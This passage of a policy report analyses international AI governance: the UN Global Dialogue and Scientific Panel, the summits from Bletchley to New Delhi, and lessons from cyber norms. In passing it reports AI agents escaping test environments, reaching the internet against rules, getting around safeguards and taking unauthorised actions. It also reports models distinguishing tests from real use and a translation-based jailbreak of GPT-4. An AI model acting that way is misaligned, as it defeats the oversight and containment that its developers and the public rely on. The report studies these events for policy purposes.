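Like the IGF, the UN's newer forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lacks authority, but it gives governments a larger role. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325, created the Dialogue and a linked body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without any member state demanding a vote.

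The resolution establishes the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and share good practice. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. The seven topics listed under that purpose begin with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and include gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Neither body covers military AI. The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary at the end.

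The Panel is meant to give these discussions a common factual basis. Its forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can come from any one country or employer. Americans can hold at most two seats, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest. The Panel's annual report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to that used by the UN's climate science panel. The Panel could report that agents are escaping their test environments more often, but could not tell governments to require a particular safeguard.

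Governments approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line, which is slow and sometimes painful but makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The resolution includes no such step for the AI Panel, so its scientists can write more freely, but governments have not accepted any of the findings when the report appears. The Panel's task is also limited to synthesising existing research. The resolution does not give it the power to test models or demand company records, which is a serious limitation where a few companies hold the best evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute discovered Mythos 5's unauthorised actions by running its own test.

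Agreement had already begun to weaken by the time the Panel had members. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 in a recorded vote that the United States had requested, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported 117 votes in favour and two against. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, became co-chairs. They were due to present a preliminary report on the first morning of the Dialogue, according to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued three weeks before it opened.

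The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gives higher counts of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* overstates attendance when it describes all 193 member states as sitting at the same table. All of them could attend, but about thirty did not if CADE's country count is right.

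eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the timetable. On the first day the Panel had an hour for its presentation, governments had two hours for statements at ministerial level, and companies, researchers and civil society had one hour between them. Had all sixty ministers used the government slot, each would have spoken for about two minutes. The afternoon and the following day went to thematic discussions, where more of an exchange was possible. The one on safe, secure and trustworthy AI had three hours on the second morning.

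### What the co-chairs' summary contains on security

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four "areas of emerging convergence" that the co-chairs identified in their summary. The first is that AI has great potential to help development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity rather than just gain access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential. The third concerns human rights throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children from AI-related harms. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a distinctive place to meet because every country belongs to it.

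The words "safety" and "security" do not appear in the four areas. The closest references are to risks in general, in the first area, and to harms to children, in the third. None of the areas mentions the theft of model weights, AI-assisted hacking, or agents that exceed their authority, and none specifies anything a developer should do.

Participants had a three-hour session on security, but the co-chairs did not include it among the points on which views were converging. The way the organisers set up the session may be part of the reason. Resolution 79/325 lists safe and secure AI as one topic and the compatibility of countries' governance approaches as another. The organisers merged them into a single session, which CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists as "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: interoperability and compatibility of approaches". A diplomat could prepare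 for that session by thinking about how the EU's rules might fit with Japan's, without considering how a company keeps an agent off the internet.

The document's status matters as much as its contents. When governments negotiate a text, their delegates go through it sentence by sentence, and any of them can propose a change, hold out for it, or insist on a vote. This pushes the wording towards what the most reluctant important government will tolerate, but other governments can later quote the text to those that accepted it. A chairs' summary needs only the chairs' approval. They can report a disagreement without resolving it, or describe views as converging because that was their impression. No government accepted the four areas just by attending the Geneva meeting, so none can be in breach of them.

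A summary can still matter if a later process starts from it. Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, must take the earlier summary into account when they consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those understandings will then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. A subject missing from the 2026 list can return in 2027, but somebody will have to argue for it.

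### Whether participants learn, converge and gain a voice

When critics complain that forums like this one decide nothing, supporters reasonably reply that discussion has value of its own, because it informs people, brings their positions closer and includes countries that other meetings leave out.

When the General Assembly set up the Dialogue, the EU's delegate predicted that the new bodies would build members' capacity through "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences", according to the United Nations. That is plausible for a country with few AI specialists. An official from a small ministry could hear the Panel's co-chairs, question people from a frontier company and go home with useful contacts. But participants' public comments on the Geneva session are mostly ceremonial praise, which is not evidence that anyone learned anything. The European Union's *Global Dialogue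 on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a speech its representative gave during the session, calls the meeting "a unique moment".

A forum can spread information that people are willing to share, but it has no means of making them disclose the rest. The Medicare intrusion and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents had already happened when the Dialogue opened, but neither company discovered its own case until after the Dialogue had closed. An OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet against the rules, but the company had not yet made this public. Delegates therefore discussed secure AI for three hours without the facts that mattered most to agent containment, because the only people who knew any of them worked for a developer.

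Some of the more practical work took place outside the Dialogue itself. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records that about 180 practitioners, officials and campaigners met for a day at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 8 July. They discussed how to bring human rights benchmarks into global AI governance after the Dialogue. They also launched a project, run by the UN human rights office and the business consultancy BSR, to build human rights checks into the design of AI products. The project might influence developers more directly than a summary addressed to governments. The organisers would presumably have launched it anyway, but the Dialogue had already brought many of the relevant people to Geneva.

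Comparing the written submissions with the co-chairs' four areas gives some evidence of whether views converged. Most groups that contributed beforehand put safety first, while governments put capacity-building first. The four areas include a whole paragraph on capacity and divides but none on safety. The other groups seem more likely to have kept their priorities than to have adopted the governments' view over two days in July. The co-chairs, both ambassadors, probably recorded what governments could agree on. The four areas are also so broad that it is hard to think of a government that would have rejected them in 2025, so agreement on them need not mean that anyone changed their mind.

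The claim about voice has the best support. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, said the Dialogue gives every government an equal seat and that developing countries take part "with full standing to shape outcomes". In some respects they clearly had that standing. One co-chair came from El Salvador, and the second area of convergence is close to what poorer countries have been asking for. Most of these countries have no comparable standing in the Council of Europe, whose AI treaty European governments largely shaped.

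An equal seat is less useful, however, to a delegation that cannot afford the journey. The resolution funds the UN's support for the Dialogue from "existing resources" and leaves the travel of poorer countries' representatives to voluntary donations from states, companies and foundations. In November 2026 Zambia complained that developing countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the second session. In Geneva, the discussion of AI divides took place at the same time as the one on AI's social and economic effects, so a country with a single expert had to choose between them. In November, after the Geneva session, Cuba was still arguing that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making the rules.

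These countries also gained a voice mainly in the UN's own deliberations. A minister from an African country could tell a frontier developer in Geneva that its agents should stay off government websites, but the developer would have no obligation to change anything.

### What happened when governments had to adopt a text

On 24 November 2026, four months after the Dialogue, the General Assembly's Second Committee considered a Russian draft whose title expressed support for the functioning of the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee deals with economic and development questions and includes all 193 member states. It approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on the UN's press release. Russian media reported 42 abstentions. On the UN's figures, 104 states voted against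 or abstained on a text that nominally supported two bodies the Assembly had created without a vote fifteen months earlier.

A split on this scale was unusual for the committee. EconoTimes reports that the committee passed a text on sand and dust storms by 179 to three at about the same time. UN General Assembly records show that it adopted a resolution on consumer product safety by 171 to two in November 2025. The United States often votes against such texts with one or two partners. This time Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay were among those voting against, and the EU, which had welcomed both bodies in 2025, also objected.

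Much of the draft resembled what the co-chairs had described as common ground in July. It called for wider access to AI for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It required respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported, and it affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together. All three ideas appear in the co-chairs' four areas, the one on human rights in nearly the same words. The draft also opposed the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations, which the four areas do not mention.

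The vote cannot show whether the convergence of July collapsed or had never existed, because governments were also judging the sponsor and the procedure. Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, a list that would make many Western governments wary of almost any text. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. The United States, however, objected to the content, which it said favoured particular technologies and approaches.

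Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed these objections as pretexts for delaying important decisions. His explanation suits Russia but doesn't fit well with how countries outside either camp behaved. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the Assembly's existing mandates for the Panel and the Dialogue, which is close to the EU's complaint. Zambia abstained because of the missing funding. India, Brazil and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Most opponents were probably rejecting this text and its authors rather than the Dialogue itself.

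Even on that reading, the vote shows how many questions a chairs' summary lets governments avoid. The July sentence about the UN's distinctive role required nothing of any government. When a similar idea appeared in a resolution, governments had to consider who had drafted it, which process it would pre-empt and who might cite it later, and they disagreed. AI security was barely part of the dispute, and nobody had yet proposed any duties for frontier developers when governments split 79 to 57. The provisions that Russian media singled out deal with access, monopolies and human rights, and the draft excludes military uses.

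The committee's approval was not final, as the full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December 2026. Adoption would not bind AI companies or the states that vote for it, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on matters like this. Governments will next have to agree on wording in the consultations on "common understandings". Only governments will negotiate the text, and other groups can only send in contributions. During the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, member states can also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue, which, unlike the IGF, do not have permanent mandates.

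## How AI summits set the international agenda

A government that hosts an AI summit has much more freedom to choose its topics than the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, who had to work from a UN resolution. The summit series has had four editions since 2023, and its subject has changed each time.

*Agenda-setting* is influence over which questions people discuss, in what terms and with what evidence, as distinct from influence over their answers. The political scientist Bernard Cohen made this distinction for newspapers in 1963, when he wrote that the press often fails to tell readers what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. Likewise, a summit could get thirty governments to spend two days discussing whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon, even if none of them changed a law afterwards. A host can also keep a question off the agenda.

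### What a host controls

A summit's title probably affects which officials a government sends. Britain called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit. A trade minister has more reason to attend an impact summit than a safety summit.

The host also decides whom to invite. Britain kept its summit small but invited China, despite objections from some politicians in its governing party. India aimed for scale. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports about 600,000 visitors and delegations from more than 100 countries.

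Governments do much of the bargaining over a declaration before the summit begins. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi text that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final version. It still has placeholders for the endorsing countries' names, but its paragraph on security is already word for word the one that governments endorsed. Some governments may have obtained changes in earlier versions, but by the time ministers arrived in New Delhi, it was probably too late to add a sentence on catastrophic risk.

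Hosts can also commission evidence and set deadlines. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament describes a "State of the Science" report on the abilities and risks of frontier AI, which Yoshua Bengio would lead after the Bletchley summit. Before the summit, British officials encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did so in the week before it opened.

The next host gets the same powers. Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

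### Severe risk in the four declarations

The table compares what governments endorsed at each summit. Singh and colleagues counted the references to "AI safety".

| Summit | Severe risk in the text | References to "AI safety" | Who endorsed it | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risks from weapons assistance and from models that evade oversight (ministers' statement) | 14 (leaders' declaration) | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China |
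| Paris, February 2025 | No description of severe risk | 6 | 57 or 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None; "potential security aspects" | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, by 31 May 2026 | No leading AI power |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments accepted that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or a failure of control. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls this "a landmark agreement". As host, the UK had reason to praise the summit, but it was unusual for the United States and China, which were competing in AI, to endorse the same statement about its catastrophic risks. Singh and colleagues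 add that countries and companies at Bletchley agreed to state-led testing of new models before release.

The Seoul summit produced two political texts with different signatories, both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry. The leaders' declaration was fairly general. The ministers' statement, issued a day later, was the most precise text on severe risk from any of the summits. It covered models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission. OpenAI's agents got around safeguards in much this way before the Hugging Face break-in two years later. The ministers also wanted proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for discussion before the Paris summit. China took part in the ministers'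 session but did not sign the statement.

The Paris statement contained no thresholds. It commended the earlier summits' work on safety and dealt mostly with sustainability, human rights and access. The United States and Britain declined to endorse it, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain complained that the text was unclear on global governance and did not adequately address the implications for national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation, and wanted the discussion to focus on AI's opportunities.

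Both countries returned for New Delhi. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Its security paragraph endorses technical solutions and voluntary measures by industry without specifying the kind of AI security. The omission of "safety" looks deliberate. Singh and colleagues note that a working group for the summit had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing resources, but the declaration describes a similar "Trusted AI Commons".

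Reports give different totals for the New Delhi Declaration because endorsements kept arriving. The total was 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia's endorsement had brought it to 92 by 31 May. That total includes the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so 90 of the endorsers are countries. Singh and colleagues report 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

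In 2023 governments named dangers that a developer might have to prevent, but in 2026 they did not describe any severe harm. This is better evidence of how the agenda changed than a word count, which is crude because every mention of the "AI Safety Summit" adds to the total.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* also lists Google, Microsoft, the Canadian company Cohere and several smaller Indian firms as signatories.

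Under the first commitment, companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems. IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region* says these findings should help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. They could be valuable because the companies hold most of the data. But each company can choose what to aggregate, and the published descriptions include no requirement to report misuse.

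The second is to improve the testing of AI across languages and cultures. Organisations and governments would work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" while keeping flexibility in their tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

Neither commitment deals with stolen weights, hacking or agents that exceed their authority. In Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to set limits on severe risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as essentially a promise to write "responsible scaling policies", in which a company ties its safeguards to its models' dangerous abilities. The New Delhi commitments set no risk limits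 and no condition under which a company must stop. However, they did not cancel the Seoul promises, so a company that signed both sets of commitments still had to keep its Seoul promises.

Testing models in multiple languages could indirectly help reduce misuse. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University found in 2023 that they could often get past GPT-4's refusals by translating forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu. A developer that tested its safeguards in more languages might find such gaps. But the commitment is mainly about whether systems work well for diverse populations, and a model can answer medical questions fluently in Zulu while its safeguards in that language remain weak.

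### The International AI Safety Report

The report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley is now called the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, just before Seoul, a full edition in January 2025, just before Paris, and a second full edition on 3 February 2026, just before New Delhi. The team also issued two shorter updates in late 2025, because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology. The report reviews existing research and does not recommend policies. Its authors come from many countries, and about thirty governments nominated experts to an advisory panel.

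The report gives officials from different governments a common account of the evidence, including where experts disagree. This helps ministries without AI specialists, which would otherwise have to choose between the claims of developers and those of campaigners. The second edition noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous behaviour before release.

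The International AI Safety Report's effect on what governments agree is harder to find. Sixteen days after the second edition appeared, governments endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that does not mention the report or the risks it describes. Its clearest influence is probably on the UN's scientific panel, which has a similar design and includes Bengio as a co-chair. UN officials could have taken that design from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but the report had already shown that AI researchers from rival countries could write such a document together.

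### The network of government institutes

At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU also endorsed a statement on cooperation between their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its initial members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

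In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and that June the United States had turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues write that the institutes' work also changed, and that the institutes now concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, seek voluntary commitments from companies and take part in standards bodies.

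The network works on how to test models so that results from one country are meaningful in another. Its most concrete products are joint testing exercises. In July 2025 members published the results of one on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. They found that seemingly minor choices in setting up a test could change an agent's results. Officials comparing two institutes' reports need to know this, but the finding is about methods, and the network has no power to delay a model's release.

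Some national institutes have done more, such as Britain's, which tested Mythos 5. This is mainly because the British government funded and staffed the institute, and had begun building its predecessor, a taskforce on frontier AI, several months before the Bletchley summit. A summit may have had more influence on Kenya's membership. Kenya has no frontier developer, so its government had less reason to think about testing frontier models until a group of other governments invited it to join.

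### Whether summits or events set the agenda

Head Topics, citing the UN's technology envoy, reported that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. AI models also changed enormously between those years, so the figures don't show whether AI summits contributed to the rise.

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem up governments' agendas. The releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 had a similar effect, and Britain announced its summit that June. On this account, the first summit responded to existing public alarm. British ministers still chose its subject, and they picked severe risks from frontier models when they could have held a meeting on jobs or copyright.

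The evidence from 2026 more clearly suggests that events, rather than declarations, lead governments' attention. In February, governments endorsed a declaration that did not mention risk, which should have lowered concern about frontier security if declarations led their attention. Concern instead rose after the agent incidents of the summer. Norway and Finland called for control of frontier models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed their call by the time of the Bridgetown summit. In September, the Commission was due to brief EU member states on recent AI incidents, according to a POLITICO report relayed by Reporter.gr. A diplomat quoted there expected Europe's talks on global cooperation to concentrate on the G7, the G20 and the UN, and did not mention the AI summits.

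France offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison because its president stayed the same while his agenda changed. President Macron hosted the 2025 summit, whose statement left out severe risk, but by November 2026 he was promoting a Paris Call for AI Security. The incidents are a more likely reason for the change than anything governments endorsed in New Delhi, though more capable models and pressure from the companies may also have contributed.

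Incidents are only part of the explanation. A break-in at Hugging Face can make a president want to act, but it does not give him a testing institute, a scientific report or foreign officials who have already worked together. The summits helped to create all of these when the subject was less urgent. They seem to have influenced governments' agendas most in 2023 and 2024, when they turned existing alarm into specific questions about thresholds and testing. There is much less evidence that they influenced agendas on frontier security after the Paris summit.

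### Trade promotion and wider participation

According to TIME, the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate global action against threats from advanced AI. By 2026, a critic could have called the New Delhi meeting a trade fair, since it had more than 300 exhibitors and, by Singh and colleagues' count, over $200 billion in investment announcements. Pledges from two Indian conglomerates add up to roughly that sum, with $110 billion from Reliance Industries over seven years and $100 billion from Adani Enterprises by 2035. The money was mostly for data centres, many of which companies would probably have built without a summit.

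The defence of the Indian summit's focus on development is that a meeting about catastrophic risk mainly interests the few countries that build frontier models. Other countries have more pressing questions, such as whether their schools and hospitals will be able to use AI at all. Singh argues that governance should not entrench the existing concentration of AI capability, and that India's summit made development a legitimate basis for global cooperation. The summit also got the United States, China and Russia to endorse the same document, which no earlier summit had done.

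Greater attention to development explains only part of the rise in endorsements from 29 at Bletchley to 92 at New Delhi. Britain had invited far fewer countries to Bletchley. It later refused to endorse the Paris text because it did not go far enough on national security, but endorsed the New Delhi text, which goes no further. Attention to development does not easily explain that change. The New Delhi text was easier to endorse because it required little of anyone. India's summit also produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which directly addresses access to computing power and other resources. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it. Many governments that agreed to "take note of" the charter in the declaration did not sign the charter itself, although it was also voluntary.

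India could have covered both frontier security and development, as the Bletchley declaration did when it described catastrophic harm and also addressed help for developing countries and the digital divide. Countries with few computer security experts have good reason to want both access to AI and protection from it. The critics are right that the summits moved away from frontier security, but the increase in participants is not evidence that this shift was necessary to bring them in.

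### What Switzerland plans for 2027

The next summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back-to-back with the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good summit, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that the Swiss government set the summit's strategic direction in August 2026 and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying it out. Tejas Bharadwaj, a Carnegie India author, thinks the summit should discuss a CERN-like institution to audit AI models independently, because most countries and small companies cannot afford to do it themselves.

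cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, listed two aims for Switzerland, putting its appeal to AI companies ahead of progress in international cooperation. He wants as little regulation as possible. The Swiss summit's published priorities are prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". This restores the word "safe" but applies it to how people use AI rather than to how companies build it. Switzerland is mainly inviting ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of government, in the hope of more concrete discussions.

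Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports a budget of six million francs, which is modest compared with earlier summits. Rösti wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further in the United Arab Emirates a year later. That would be new for the series, in which each host has more or less started over.

Some Swiss members of parliament, from all six parliamentary groups, want a different agenda for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. They have asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, provide more resources and work towards results that others can verify, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Gerhard Andrey, of the Greens, considers extreme risks especially urgent. Isabelle Chappuis, of the Centre party, raised automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

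## What voluntary norms achieved in cybersecurity

The AI summits began only in 2023, so there has been little time to see whether voluntary texts change conduct. Diplomacy on hacking has a longer record. UN experts agreed on voluntary rules for states in 2015, France opened a broader declaration to companies and campaigners in 2018, and Britain and France have led talks on the trade in hacking tools since 2024. Governments call many of these rules "norms", but under political scientists' stricter definition, a rule that every government has endorsed may still not be a norm.

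### The four parts of a norm

*Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict* (Healey and Maurer, 2016) quotes Peter Katzenstein's definition of norms as "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) divides this definition into four parts. *Identity* is the group that the norm covers, such as states, doctors or AI developers. *Behaviour* is what members of the group should do or avoid. *Propriety* is the belief that the behaviour is right or wrong, whether it comes from law, religion or professional pride. *Shared expectation* means that members hold this belief and count on one another to act on it.

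If a government's hackers never attack foreign hospitals because they think it would be wrong and know that other governments expect restraint, they are following a norm. But they may simply have nothing to gain from such an attack, and their conduct would look the same. A signed text doesn't prove that a norm exists either, because, as a 2017 Carnegie Endowment essay puts it, "something is not a norm just because someone says so".

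*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how norms spread. In the stage it calls *emergence*, a few committed people try to persuade governments that some conduct is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, did this in the 1860s when he campaigned for armies to treat medical staff as neutral. Evidence of emergence is fairly easy to find because it consists of known advocates, a proposed wording and a few governments willing to adopt it.

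In a *cascade*, states adopt a norm in quick succession, many of them because others have and they want to look respectable. Finnemore and Sikkink thought this rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm, though some states matter more than others. About sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Evidence of a cascade for a hacking norm would be a run of new supporters, including governments that had resisted it, and some change in what they do, since states might sign only because others have.

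*Internalisation* means that people follow the norm without thinking much about it. Officials put it into laws and training, and campaigning stops because hardly anyone disagrees. Women's right to vote has reached this stage in most countries. In hacking, the evidence would be an intelligence agency whose staff routinely rule out certain targets, even when an attack would be useful and nobody would find out, but outsiders rarely get to see such decisions.

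### The eleven UN norms

Healey and Maurer suggested that 2015 could be called the year of global cyber norms; they had found almost none a few years earlier. The main reason was a report in which UN experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for states. Under these norms, a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or attack the teams that respond to its computer emergencies. It should also not knowingly let hackers use its territory for internationally wrongful acts. Several others concern cooperation, such as helping a country under attack and reporting software flaws. The infrastructure norm covers only activity that breaks a state's obligations under international law, and governments disagree about how that law applies to hacking.

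A Russian expert helped to write the norms, and the General Assembly endorsed the report without a vote on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Britain and the United States later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied responsibility.

All UN members formally reaffirmed the norms in 2021. Such fast endorsement is not enough to show a norm cascade, because governments endorsed the norms all at once and gave up nothing by doing so. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of whether they expected one another to behave differently.

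No official body monitors compliance with the norms. States can report on themselves, and UN Secretary-General Guterres proposed an independent accountability mechanism in 2023. The UN has since created a permanent body on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism, which was due to hold its first official meeting in July 2026. It works by consensus, so a state accused of an attack could block any finding against it. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry coalition, tries to measure the state of international cybersecurity in *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026). The thermometer reads 95 degrees, lower than the year before, although the coalition thinks the situation has got worse. The coalition changed the scale between the two readings, so they can't be used to track the norms.

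Some things have changed, mostly what governments say. After attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, states explicitly included health care in the infrastructure they were not supposed to attack. About thirty states have also published their views on how international law applies to hacking.

The best-documented change in conduct from that period followed a separate agreement between Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping in September 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply. However, the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and Obama had been threatening sanctions. The agreement may have helped, but FireEye's figures don't show how much of the decline was due to it rather than to the sanctions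 threat or changes inside China.

### Why a breached norm may still matter

A norm can be useful even to the victims of a breach, because they can call it a violation. In July 2022, hackers disabled many of the Albanian government's online services. Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations that September. The United States supported the accusation and cited the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. Two days later, it imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry.

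The norm allowed Albania and its allies to accuse Iran not only of causing harm but also of breaking a rule that Iran, like every other UN member, had endorsed. In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception confirms the rule. A government that denies an attack may also be confirming the rule, since it evidently doesn't want to argue that the attack was acceptable.

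The objection is that states can easily deny responsibility. Iran had to bear the sanctions and the broken relations, and Albania's allies would probably have supported it in 2022 even if the UN experts had never met. Naming also requires willing governments. Public accusations are infrequent, which weakens their deterrent effect, according to Rice and Lindsey Curtet's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025). France accused Iran after hackers broke into refrigerators in about 700 supermarkets in October 2026 and spoiled tons of food, and similar incidents followed in several other countries, according to Chatham House's *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* (2026).

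The norm probably influenced the wording of the accusation against Iran more than the penalty. That still helps a small state, which can cite a common rule when it asks for support and has little else to offer.

### The Paris Call of 2018

President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, during the Internet Governance Forum's annual meeting in Paris. It is separate from the 2026 Paris Call for AI Security. States, companies, universities and campaign groups can all support it. Some of its nine principles repeat the UN norms, and others go further. For example, supporters should protect elections from interference, prevent the spread of malicious software, and stop companies from hacking back at their attackers.

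About fifty states, including every EU member, supported the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace at its launch. Support later grew to about eighty states and some 700 companies. Russia and China did not join. The United States joined in November 2021, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced its support during a visit to Paris.

Finnemore and Sikkink would start to look for a cascade once about a third of the world's states had joined, and eighty is well over a third. But most of the eighty joined at the beginning, so growth slowed when a cascade would have sped it up. The American decision is the best sign of a cascade, because a powerful government that had resisted changed its mind. However, the decision followed a change of president, which explains it at least as well as pressure from other supporters does.

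Supporters formed six working groups in late 2020, on subjects such as the security of technology suppliers. One group worked on an index of stability in cyberspace, which might have become a way to monitor conduct. The Call still has no procedure for checking what its supporters do. No study appears to have compared their conduct before and after joining, or compared it with that of states that stayed out.

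Hungary's case suggests how much freedom the Paris Call leaves its supporters. Hungary supported the Call, which includes a principle against spreading malicious tools. In November 2021, a senior politician from Hungary's ruling party admitted that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that can take over a phone. The government maintained that it had acted lawfully, and the Call did not require it to explain the purchase to the other supporters.

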